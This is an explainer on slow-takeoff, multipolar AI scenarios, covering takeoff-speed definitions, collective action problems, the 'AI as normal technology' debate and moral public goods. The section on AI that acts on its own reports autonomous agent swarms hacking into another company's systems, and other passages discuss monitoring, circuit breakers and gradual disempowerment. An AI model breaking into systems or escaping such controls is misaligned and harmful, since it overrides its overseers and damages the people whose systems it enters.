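# Slow takeoff with widely shared, broadly aligned AI: what kind of world it leads to

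## What the scenario assumes

Slow takeoff with widely shared, broadly aligned AI is a family of scenarios about the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In these scenarios, the change takes years or decades, many people, firms and states have capable AI of their own, and the AI mostly does what its users ask. These assumptions rule out two well-known dangers, AI that turns against its makers and a single owner of AI who rules everyone else. People in such a world could have better medicine, cheaper goods and expert help with almost anything, but they could still fail at problems that need joint action, such as climate change, arms races and the control of dangerous technologies.

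In an ordinary week in this scenario, a household's AI reads a scan from the hospital, moves the family to a cheaper electricity contract and teaches the younger child fractions. A haulage firm in the same town has an AI that plans routes, keeps the accounts and bids for contracts against rivals whose AI is about as good. The government's AI drafts the budget, finds fraud in tax returns and designs a missile defence. All of these systems work properly and do what their users ask. But cheaper haulage puts more lorries on the road, and the climate warms a little faster. The country next door learns of the missile defence and orders more missiles, designed by its own equally obedient AI.

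### Three assumptions that can fail separately

The scenario assumes that AI arrives gradually, is widely distributed and is broadly aligned. These assumptions are independent of each other, although writers often treat them as a package. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, lists takeoff speed and the concentration of power among AI systems as separate dimensions. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, has one axis for whether progress is fast or gradual and another for whether there is one dominant developer or many.

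AI can fail to be widely shared even if progress is slow and the systems are broadly aligned. In the CFG scenario "Plateau", progress slows, small models run on phones and laptops, and in the better of two endings nearly everyone has cheap, useful AI by 2029. Progress is also gradual in "Big AI", and AI agents are useful if imperfect assistants, but the cost of training keeps out newcomers and five American firms come to dominate the market. In one ending, some of these firms hint that they may leave the European Union, where businesses have come to depend on them.

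Powerful AI could also arrive suddenly and still be widely shared and broadly aligned. If a research group published a method that made existing models far more capable within weeks, and anyone with ordinary hardware could use it, millions of people would have powerful, obedient AI before any parliament had changed a law in response.

Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* describes an argument by the researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace in which AI arrives gradually and spreads through the whole economy before anyone has solved the alignment problem. Human values then slowly lose their influence on what happens. The argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump or a single winner.

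### How slow is slow

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. A slow takeoff takes years or decades, so weaker AI reshapes the world before the strongest AI exists. A fast takeoff takes months or less, usually because AI systems are helping to build better ones.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. The test now cited most often comes from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), which calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

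In Christiano's slow takeoff, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means average growth of about 19% a year, since 2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19, while doubling in one year means growth of 100%.

The world economy has never grown at anything like 19% a year. The Australian Industry Group's *Global forecasts July 2026* (2026) gives the International Monetary Fund's forecast as 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. At 3%, the economy takes about 23 years to double. The economic historian Angus Maddison, cited by the blogger Marques-Mendes, judged 1950 to 1973 the best period on record, with world income per head rising by nearly 3% a year. China grew faster for longer, at 8.1% a year per head between 1978 and 2022, according to the economist Branko Milanović, whom Tooze quotes in *Chartbook 450 Modern growth surges*. Milanović considers this unmatched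 in history for so many people over so long a time, but it is still less than half of 19%.

A takeoff can pass the test and still feel abrupt to those who live through it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100 and AI output starts at about 1, AI output goes to 4, 11, 33, 100 and then 300. Total output grows by about 2% in the first year, then by 7%, 20%, 50% and 100%. It almost exactly doubles over the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. The takeoff then counts as slow, even though AI grows from about a hundredth of the economy to three quarters of it in five years. Real AI is not a perfect substitute for every worker, so the model is not a forecast.

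A slow takeoff would also fit most of economic history. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, AI Impacts checked estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC for cases in which the economy doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases, both over by 3000 BC, and the records for the older one are sparse. The industrial revolution was not one of them, so it counts as slow by this standard.

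The word "slow" has annoyed people for years. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon objects that it means "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner because people use each generation of AI to help develop the next. Raemon worries that policymakers will hear "slow" and conclude that they have plenty of time.

Some writers do expect a slow takeoff to leave plenty of time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology" and expect its large effects to take decades. In their view, according to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), people and institutions continue to mediate AI's effects. The difference between the two meanings of "slow" matters a good deal for joint action. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, fourteen years after the 1973 discovery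 that these chemicals damage the ozone layer, and diplomats regard that as a success. At a steady 19% a year, the world economy would grow elevenfold in that time.

### Many owners, and AI that obeys each of them

A world is unipolar if one actor dominates it, and multipolar if several or many actors hold comparable power. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, calls the expectation of a single winner "AI monotheism". On this view, the first developer of self-improving AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others, and everything afterwards depends on that AI's goals.

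There are ordinary commercial reasons to expect more than one powerful AI system. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, start with one person delegating a task to one such system and argue that this arrangement would not last. Outsiders would want a share of control, and the creators might disagree about how to use the system. The creators would also have a financial incentive to sell copies, and other research groups would try to build their own. The result would be many people delegating to many systems, whereas most technical safety research up to then had studied one person delegating to one system.

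It is not obvious whether a world with one AI project or several would be safer. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a single project would reduce the competitive pressure to cut corners on safety, but it could give a few people too much power.

When AI systems have many owners, the scenario has to specify whom the systems are aligned with. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes into account the welfare of everybody it affects. In the paper's example of a failure of direct alignment, a developer who wants an unbiased filter for job applications removes race from the training data, but the system reconstructs it from names, addresses and schools. Social alignment fails when another developer's recommendation model keeps people on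 a social network, as he intended, but also polarises the country, and he leaves it running after he finds out.

The scenario assumes that AI is broadly aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its own user or owner wants (direct alignment) within ordinary legal and moral limits. Such an AI would refuse to help with a murder, but it would help underbid a rival haulier or design a missile defence, since law and common morality allow both.

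### When sensible choices add up badly

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no say in the action that caused it. Examples are the lorries' exhaust and the alarm that a missile defence causes in neighbouring countries. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that large numbers of AI systems will produce more externalities, because each system optimises for its own goal while all the others change its surroundings.

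Externalities can trap people in one outcome when they would all prefer another. For example, suppose two states, A and B, can each restrain their weapons programme or race ahead. Both start with 3 points. A state that races gains 1 point, and its neighbour loses 2. Each cell of the table lists A's result first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

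If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does best by acting alone, though all would be better off acting together.

Suppose both governments have an excellent AI adviser that is fully aligned with its government's goals. Each adviser correctly recommends racing. If AI also makes both countries richer, adding 10 points to every cell, the recommendation stays the same. It changes only if something alters the differences between the cells, such as an enforceable treaty with a fine of more than 1 point for racing. Such a treaty has transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners and of negotiating and enforcing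 an agreement. Much of the later disagreement is about whether AI would lower them.

A stable climate has the same structure with more players. It is a public good, meaning everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid for it. Suppose a country spends 1 billion dollars on cutting emissions and prevents 5 billion dollars of damage worldwide. If a tenth of that benefit falls inside its borders, the country gets back only half a billion, so it is cheaper to free-ride, enjoying the benefit while others pay. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds the same obstacle in AI safety, where developers can free-ride on each other's safety work, and a company that sincerely wants to be careful cannot credibly promise to stay careful unless somebody outside can enforce the promise.

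Real situations are more complicated than the table. Two states that face the same choice every year can each respond to the other's racing by racing too, and that threat may keep both restrained if each can see what the other is doing. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies the choice between restraint and advance to AI development as a whole, counting laboratories, deployers and states as players, but acknowledges that this does not show they all face the same payoffs. The evidence from AI systems is also limited. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites experiments in which groups of AI agents behave badly despite safety training and shared objectives, but notes that none of the experiments established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

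### How the question arose

Early writers on AI risk had little reason to ask any of this. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter. Adamczewski shows how much of the book's case depended on a sudden jump in capability. If such a jump happens, the first system's goals determine the outcome, and it hardly matters whether neighbouring states can agree on missiles. Without the jump, it is hard to see how one AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, or why people could not find and fix alignment failures by trial and error.

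Christiano's essay of February 2018 disputed the idea of a sudden jump. He argued that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, and that one will already transform the world. In a companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he allowed that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to this pattern. AI Impacts published much the same idea at about the same time in *Will AI see sudden progress?* Neither side was as certain as later summaries suggest. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a history of the debate by the blogger Scott Alexander. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, supported work on AI safety but complained in an interview that the classic arguments for AI risk had received too little scrutiny, given the money and careers that already depended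 on them. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* introduces the interview.

Addison (2021), in *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, had expected a fast takeoff and a unipolar world for years, but was now "at least half-persuaded" that takeoff would be slow and the world multipolar, and admitted to having much less idea what to do in that case. Others still defended the older view. A month later, in an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds.

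There are five views about where a slow, multipolar and broadly aligned takeoff leads, and a sixth that it won't happen. The first is that AI will spread slowly through the economy and institutions will adapt as it does. The second is that people will grow rich while the problems they share stay unsolved. The third, which is more hopeful, is that AI agents will make agreements so easy to reach that many of those problems become manageable. The fourth, called gradual disempowerment, is that people will lose influence once the economy and the state no longer need them, without any sudden seizure of power. The fifth is that competition may reward whoever gives up human values to get ahead. The sixth is that takeoff will be fast, with AI improving AI, and that one actor will lead.

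## The view that AI spreads slowly and institutions adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything and stayed under human control. They want AI to be widely available, but they don't count on alignment. In their account, AI mostly does what its users want because people test it, watch it and switch it off when it goes wrong. They decline to predict what comes after the world they describe. They point out that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, people could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but trying to predict computers would have been futile.

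### From a new model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, and it may require changes to firms, customs and laws. In an example from a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms take up the tool in large numbers.

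Invention depends on computing power, money and researchers' willingness to try unfashionable ideas. The number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but the field neglected neural networks for decades before they succeeded. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study of over a billion citations, in which Johan Chu and James Evans found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, the later stages would still delay the effects.

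Product development is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, since better cars can drive in more conditions and collect better data, but their development took over two decades because developers couldn't let unreliable cars practise freely on public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor call the general problem the "capability-reliability gap". They and their coauthors have since proposed measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so developers may have to teach AI the work one sector, or even one firm, at a time.

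Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish having access to AI from using it. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), reports that almost a year after "thinking" models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. These figures are old by the standards of AI, but in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) still found the spread of generative AI ordinary enough to be boring.

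Their main example of diffusion is the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David found that electric power added little to measured productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station. Steam-powered factories had one central power plant, and owners gained little by only replacing it with electricity. The gains came when they redesigned the whole layout around production lines, which required new buildings, more autonomy for workers, and different hiring and training. In a conversation with Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan called this kind of adaptation the last and most time-consuming step.

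### Where mistakes are costly

The evidence for slow diffusion is strongest where errors can hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting outcomes such as crime or child maltreatment. In most of them, institutions still used decades-old statistical techniques, usually regression on a few hand-picked variables.

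Hospitals have had reason to be careful. The health-records company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in Epic's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already begun to treat. Regulation also slows adoption. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act places strict requirements on high-risk uses.

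All this shows that institutions that have to answer for their mistakes are cautious. It is weaker evidence about users who don't, such as criminals. Most of the systems on the list also predate language models, and a doctor can consult a chatbot without waiting for the hospital to buy one. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, though much of that use was for mundane tasks such as transcription. About 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

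### Why people would stay in control

People who fear losing control of AI usually imagine an AI far more intelligent than any human. Narayanan and Kapoor think that power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they compare it with people who are using AI. In chess, the human partner adds almost nothing, but they expect few other tasks to be like chess. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

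They accept that AI may keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but they want to stop it from acquiring power, using methods from older kinds of engineering. An operator can give a system access only to what its job requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it for odd behaviour and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set threshold. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person would end up approving decisions without checking them, or the business would lose customers to a less careful rival. They expect supervising AI to take up a growing share of human work instead, much as factory workers went from manual labour to overseeing machines.

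Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to do most of the work of controlling AI out of self-interest, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth having. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never be put in charge of a factory. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

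Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample to their own market argument. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms in their feeds, and regulators were slow to act. They explain that people can usually trace a crash to a faulty car, whereas researchers still disagree about how feeds affect users. The market argument therefore works best for harms with an obvious cause, and many harms in a world full of AI may not have one.

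### Resilience instead of restriction

Many people who worry about dangerous AI want to limit who can have it, through export controls, licences or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation and reject it. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would have to enforce the limits ever more harshly. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, and that restrictions might delay the spread of capable models by a few months at most. Restrictions would also leave more people dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could expose all of them.

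Their alternative is resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or phishing, but spam filters, browser warnings and staff training help protect people no matter who wrote it. To guard against biological weapons, they want suppliers to screen orders for synthetic biology and governments to track dangerous materials. They also want defenders to have powerful AI, so that they can find the holes in their own systems before attackers do. How well that works depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to do harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm.

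Resilience also covers a free press, protection for whistleblowers and several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of these measures would help no matter what AI turns out to be. But they admit that policies that spread AI more widely, such as promoting open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

### Shared problems stay political

If AI is a normal technology, collective action problems remain political problems, and governments will handle them about as well as before. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss one such problem at length, the race between companies to cut corners on safety. American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies all competed this way, because the harm from accidents fell on other people. This ended when regulators made companies responsible for the harm through inspections,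 standards and liability. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend regulating AI the same way, one sector at a time.

They are less worried about races between countries. A country that lets its hospitals use unsafe AI mostly harms its own patients, so it has little to gain from lax rules. They compare this with nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, never set off an arms race. But their analysis excludes military AI, so it doesn't show that two states designing missiles against each other would avoid a race. The argument also doesn't apply to climate change, where most of the damage from one country's emissions falls on other countries. For problems like these, the view implies that governments would still need treaties, which would be about as hard to negotiate as they are now.

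Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to use AI to advance their own interests, and they list inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power among the likely results. They also observe that in law and scientific research, productivity gains can feed arms races that add little value to society. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit file ten times as many documents, neither gains an advantage and the judge has more to read.

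Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on reform in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* than in their earlier work. They describe institutions as a source of stability that also needs "serious reforms", and they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and expect technology to fit around them. If clinical trials hold up new medicines, for example, they ask whether drug testing could be made faster. Slow diffusion gives governments time for such reforms, but reformers still need the votes to pass them.

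### What "normal" does not mean

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they don't mean that its effects will be mundane or predictable. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. According to the guide, AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had expected had not happened by September 2025.

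Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" doesn't predict that AI will stop improving. They expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a single weak model nor a single breakthrough would settle whether they are right. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, some of them warmed to the essay, which Narayanan and Kapoor called strange. They concede that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but they doubted that it would convey how far they disagree with people who expect superintelligence.

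*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI will gradually replace people in much of what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025 with the team behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, though a more gradual route to it could still fit their view. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

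### AI that speeds its own adoption

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team's reply to the original essay, disputes both that AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. Factory owners took decades to adapt to electricity, partly because they had to discover by trial and error how to organise a factory around it. A capable enough AI might work out the new layout itself, connect the old machinery and train the staff. An AI that could step into a job as a new employee does might require hardly any reorganisation.

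Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the important bottlenecks lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In July 2026 Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" such a break occurs. Kapoor and colleagues now plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first test, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The bottleneck argument is convincing for clinical trials, which have to wait for patients' bodies to respond. It is less convincing for an accounts department, where much of the delay comes from people working out how to use new software.

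### AI that acts on its own

Calling AI a tool implies that someone controls it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, and calls for urgent work on alignment and governance. The worry that no one may be in control gained some support in July 2026, when swarms of autonomous agents created by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) mentions this episode among the reasons for public anxiety.

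Narayanan and Kapoor's position already allows for misbehaving agents. In the joint statement, they agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems. They would defend against a rogue agent much as they would against a human hacker, by hardening the target. The AI 2027 team accepts that such controls help with weaker systems but expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The July incident complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI must prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, because agents that break into a company's network gain access without first earning that trust.

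### Harms that arrive before the defences

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the view's economic claims but not its claims about safety. Replying to Thompson (2026) in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They recall that teenagers once brought down leading shopping sites, before better patching, automated testing and rewards for reporting bugs strengthened the defences. They don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default, and say schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

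Narayanan and Kapoor still prefer resilience to emergency powers, because they expect governments to keep extending those powers as AI improves. But resilience depends on the same slow institutions. A hospital has to fund and buy better security and train its staff, while an attacker needs only a model and a target. They admit that the US federal government is poor at the legislation, funding and coordination that resilience requires. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. They propose repairing ordinary policymaking but don't estimate how long that would take.

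## The view that people grow rich and shared problems stay unsolved

The second view is that people would grow rich but leave many shared problems unsolved, even if schools, hospitals and firms all adapted to AI in time and everyone had an AI that worked well. Each person's AI would work for that person, and hardly anyone would want to pay alone for a solution.

### What people would ask for

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett predicts that people with aligned AI will mostly use it to increase their own consumption. He treats aligned AI as a large increase in wealth and looks at what people do with wealth now. In 2019, the median US household spent 3.1% of its money on gifts and charity. People today are many times richer than their ancestors, but they still mostly look after themselves, their families and their friends. Barnett also doubts that anyone could sell a more saintly AI, since few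 employers would hire a worker who served humanity instead of the employer.

An AI can obey the law and common morality and still serve selfish ends. For example, most people eat meat, although many of them privately dislike the suffering it causes, and an AI that followed prevailing norms would help them plan meals with meat.

Some people object that Barnett defines alignment too narrowly. They want the word to cover the whole project of making AI turn out well, partly to remind AI companies that they owe the world more than obedient products. Barnett replies, correctly, that his prediction about how people will use AI doesn't depend on how anyone defines alignment. The critics want something close to what Korinek and Balwit call social alignment, but somebody would still have to buy an AI aligned in that way, or a government would have to require it.

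The possibility that selfish wants run out is harder to dismiss. Someone a thousand times richer than they are today might have nothing left to buy for themselves and spend the rest on moral causes. Barnett thinks this is unclear, because it isn't obvious that people today give away a larger share of their income than their poorer ancestors did.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that alignment does not "compose", meaning that a group of aligned AI systems won't necessarily produce a good result together. One of its examples is software that decides where to send the police. Officers record more crime wherever they are sent, so the software sends even more officers to the same places. This can happen even if the records accurately reflect the crime rate wherever officers patrol. Another example is a public office that invites comments or applications. The effort of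 writing them used to keep the numbers down. If everyone's AI can write hundreds, the office can't cope, even though no AI has disobeyed anyone. These cases show that AI systems can obey their users and still produce bad results collectively, but not how often this would happen or how bad the results would be.

### Things that everyone wants and nobody buys

The most precise account of one such failure is *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons but few would pay for alone, such as an end to factory farming or to poverty in distant countries.

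Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that the sight of poverty distressed him, and that he benefited equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid for it. People might therefore all be willing to give if everyone else did, but give less without that assurance.

Paul Christiano gave the problem its present name in *Moral public goods* (2020), where he imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble is as rich as 10,000 peasants and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants put together, so he cares about any one peasant a millionth as much as about himself. If a coin does 10,000 times more good to a peasant than to a noble, giving one away is worth a hundredth of a coin to the noble, so he keeps it. But if the king takes one coin from every noble and gives it to the peasants,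 they receive a thousand coins. That is worth ten coins to each noble, who has lost only one, so all the nobles would support the tax even though none of them would give a coin on his own.

### Ten billion people with 10,000 dollars each

In a larger case from Forethought, ten billion people share 100 trillion dollars equally, so each has 10,000 dollars to divide among three kinds of spending. Basics include food, shelter and luxuries, and each extra dollar spent on them matters less than the one before. Private projects matter only to the person who pays for them, but each extra dollar spent on them is worth as much as the one before. Forethought imagines a distant future in which people own galaxies and might fill them with simulations of themselves. The shared good is something everyone values, such as new civilisations full of happy people.

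Each person's satisfaction, u, depends on all three:

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

Here x is what the person spends on basics, y is what they spend on private projects, and g is what all ten billion people together spend on the shared good.

Without an agreement, people put each dollar where it adds most to their own satisfaction. A dollar for private projects always adds 0.025. A dollar for the shared good adds 5 × 10⁻¹², which is five billion times less, so nobody buys any. A dollar for basics adds 1/(2√x), which is more than 0.025 at first but falls to 0.025 when x reaches 400. Each person therefore spends 400 dollars on basics and the other 9,600 on private projects. Ten billion people spend 4 trillion dollars on basics, 96 trillion on private projects and nothing on the shared good.

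Now suppose they have a binding agreement under which everyone contributes a dollar whenever one person does. Each person's dollar then brings 10 billion dollars to the shared good, which adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to that person's satisfaction. A dollar spent on private projects adds only 0.025, so nobody spends anything on them. Basics are worth buying only until the satisfaction from another dollar of them, 1/(2√x), falls to 0.05, which happens when x is 100. Each person therefore spends 100 dollars on basics and 9,900 on the shared good, for totals of 1 trillion and 99 trillion dollars.

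| | Basics | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten billion people, no agreement** | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| **Ten billion people, binding agreement** | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |
| **One ruler who owns everything** | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |

The formula gives each person a satisfaction of 260 without the agreement and 505 with it. But someone who stayed out while everyone else paid would reach 755, because they would keep their 10,000 dollars and still enjoy almost all of the shared good. The ten billion people here face the same dilemma as the two states with missiles.

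The numbers are only illustrative, and changing them can abruptly change the result. In this example, an agreement needs more than 5 billion members. With 4 billion, each person's dollar would add only 0.02, and people would again prefer to fund private projects. Forethought thinks people may well value their own projects only a few thousand or a few million times as much as the shared good, in which case far smaller groups could make a worthwhile deal.

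The prediction that uncoordinated people give nothing is too strong. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that if people gave only because they cared about the result, the fraction who gave would shrink to zero as the economy grew. Real charity doesn't follow this pattern, so people must also have other motives, which might include the pleasure of giving or wanting to be seen to give. These motives bring in some money, but it may not be enough, and it may not go where it would do the most good.

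### When a single ruler would spend more

In the table, the ruler gives as little to the shared good as people who can't coordinate. This changes if people value extra spending on private projects, as well as on basics, less and less as they spend more. Forethought shows that for a range of such preferences, the shared good gets less money when wealth is spread among people who can't coordinate than when a single ruler holds it.

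In a simple example, a hundred people share an economy with 100 dollars, and each person's satisfaction is √x + ⅓√g, where x is that person's private spending and g is total spending on a shared good. A ruler who owned all 100 dollars would spend 90 on himself and 10 on the shared good, because further private spending would add little to his satisfaction. If each person has 1 dollar and decides separately, they give about 11 cents in total, because their private wants are still pressing. With a binding agreement, they give almost 92 dollars. Widely shared wealth therefore provides more for the shared good than a single owner would if people can coordinate, and less if they can't.

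A ruler who owns everything can sometimes spend more on a shared good than even a coordinated crowd would. Suppose that each person wants exactly 1 dollar for themselves, has no use for private spending beyond that, and wouldn't give up that dollar under any agreement to fund the shared good. The ruler sets aside 1 dollar before funding it, while a crowd of a hundred sets aside 100. This assumes that the ruler cares about the shared good at least as much as ordinary people do, which is a strong assumption about someone who has acquired everything.

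Economists had found something similar in ordinary charity. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, showed that redistributing income has no effect on the supply of a public good if the same people keep contributing. If equality makes some contributors stop giving, voluntary supply tends to fall. Brunner (1997), in *An Empirical Test of Neutrality and the Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested this with gifts to public radio in 183 American localities. Anyone within range can listen without paying, and each station depends on people nearby. After controlling for average income, population, education, age and government support, Brunner found that more unequal places gave more. On one of his measures, a locality one standard deviation more unequal than another raised about a fifth more money.

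*The Voluntary Provision of Public Goods under Varying Income Distributions* (Chan, Mestelman and colleagues, 1996) tested the same theory in a laboratory and found that groups behaved as it predicts but individuals didn't. Poorer participants gave more than predicted and richer ones gave less. Giving to public radio is also very different from giving to end poverty, since donors listen to public radio themselves. Still, the evidence makes it hard to assume that people will pay for what they share just because many of them have AI and wealth.

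### Why contracts fail even among capable agents

Making negotiation easier doesn't stop people from hoping that others will pay for shared goods. Forethought at first hoped that people could fund these goods by voluntary contract. Very capable AI should make it easier to negotiate and to make promises that others can trust, and people who expect AI agents to bargain on everyone's behalf are relying on both effects.

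The obvious tool is an assurance contract, in which people promise to pay only if enough others do. If the contract requires everybody to sign, nobody can enjoy the good without paying, but a single refusal cancels the contract. Someone may refuse out of stubbornness, or because the organiser misjudged what they wanted. If a thousand people are each independently 99% likely to sign, the chance that all do is about one in 23,000.

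Requiring only 90% of the signatures makes the contract sturdier but brings back free-riding. Suppose each of the thousand people values a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent. If at least 900 sign, each signatory pays a dollar. If fewer sign, nobody pays. With exactly 900 signatures, the $900 spent is worth $9 to each person, including the 100 who didn't pay.

One person's signature makes no difference if fewer than 899 others sign. If exactly 899 others sign, that person's signature triggers the contract and gains them 8 dollars. If 900 or more others sign, the contract takes effect anyway, and signing only costs that person a dollar. So if everyone else is going to sign, it is better not to. Forethought finds an equilibrium in which each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract then takes effect only about a third of the time. In another equilibrium, nobody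 signs.

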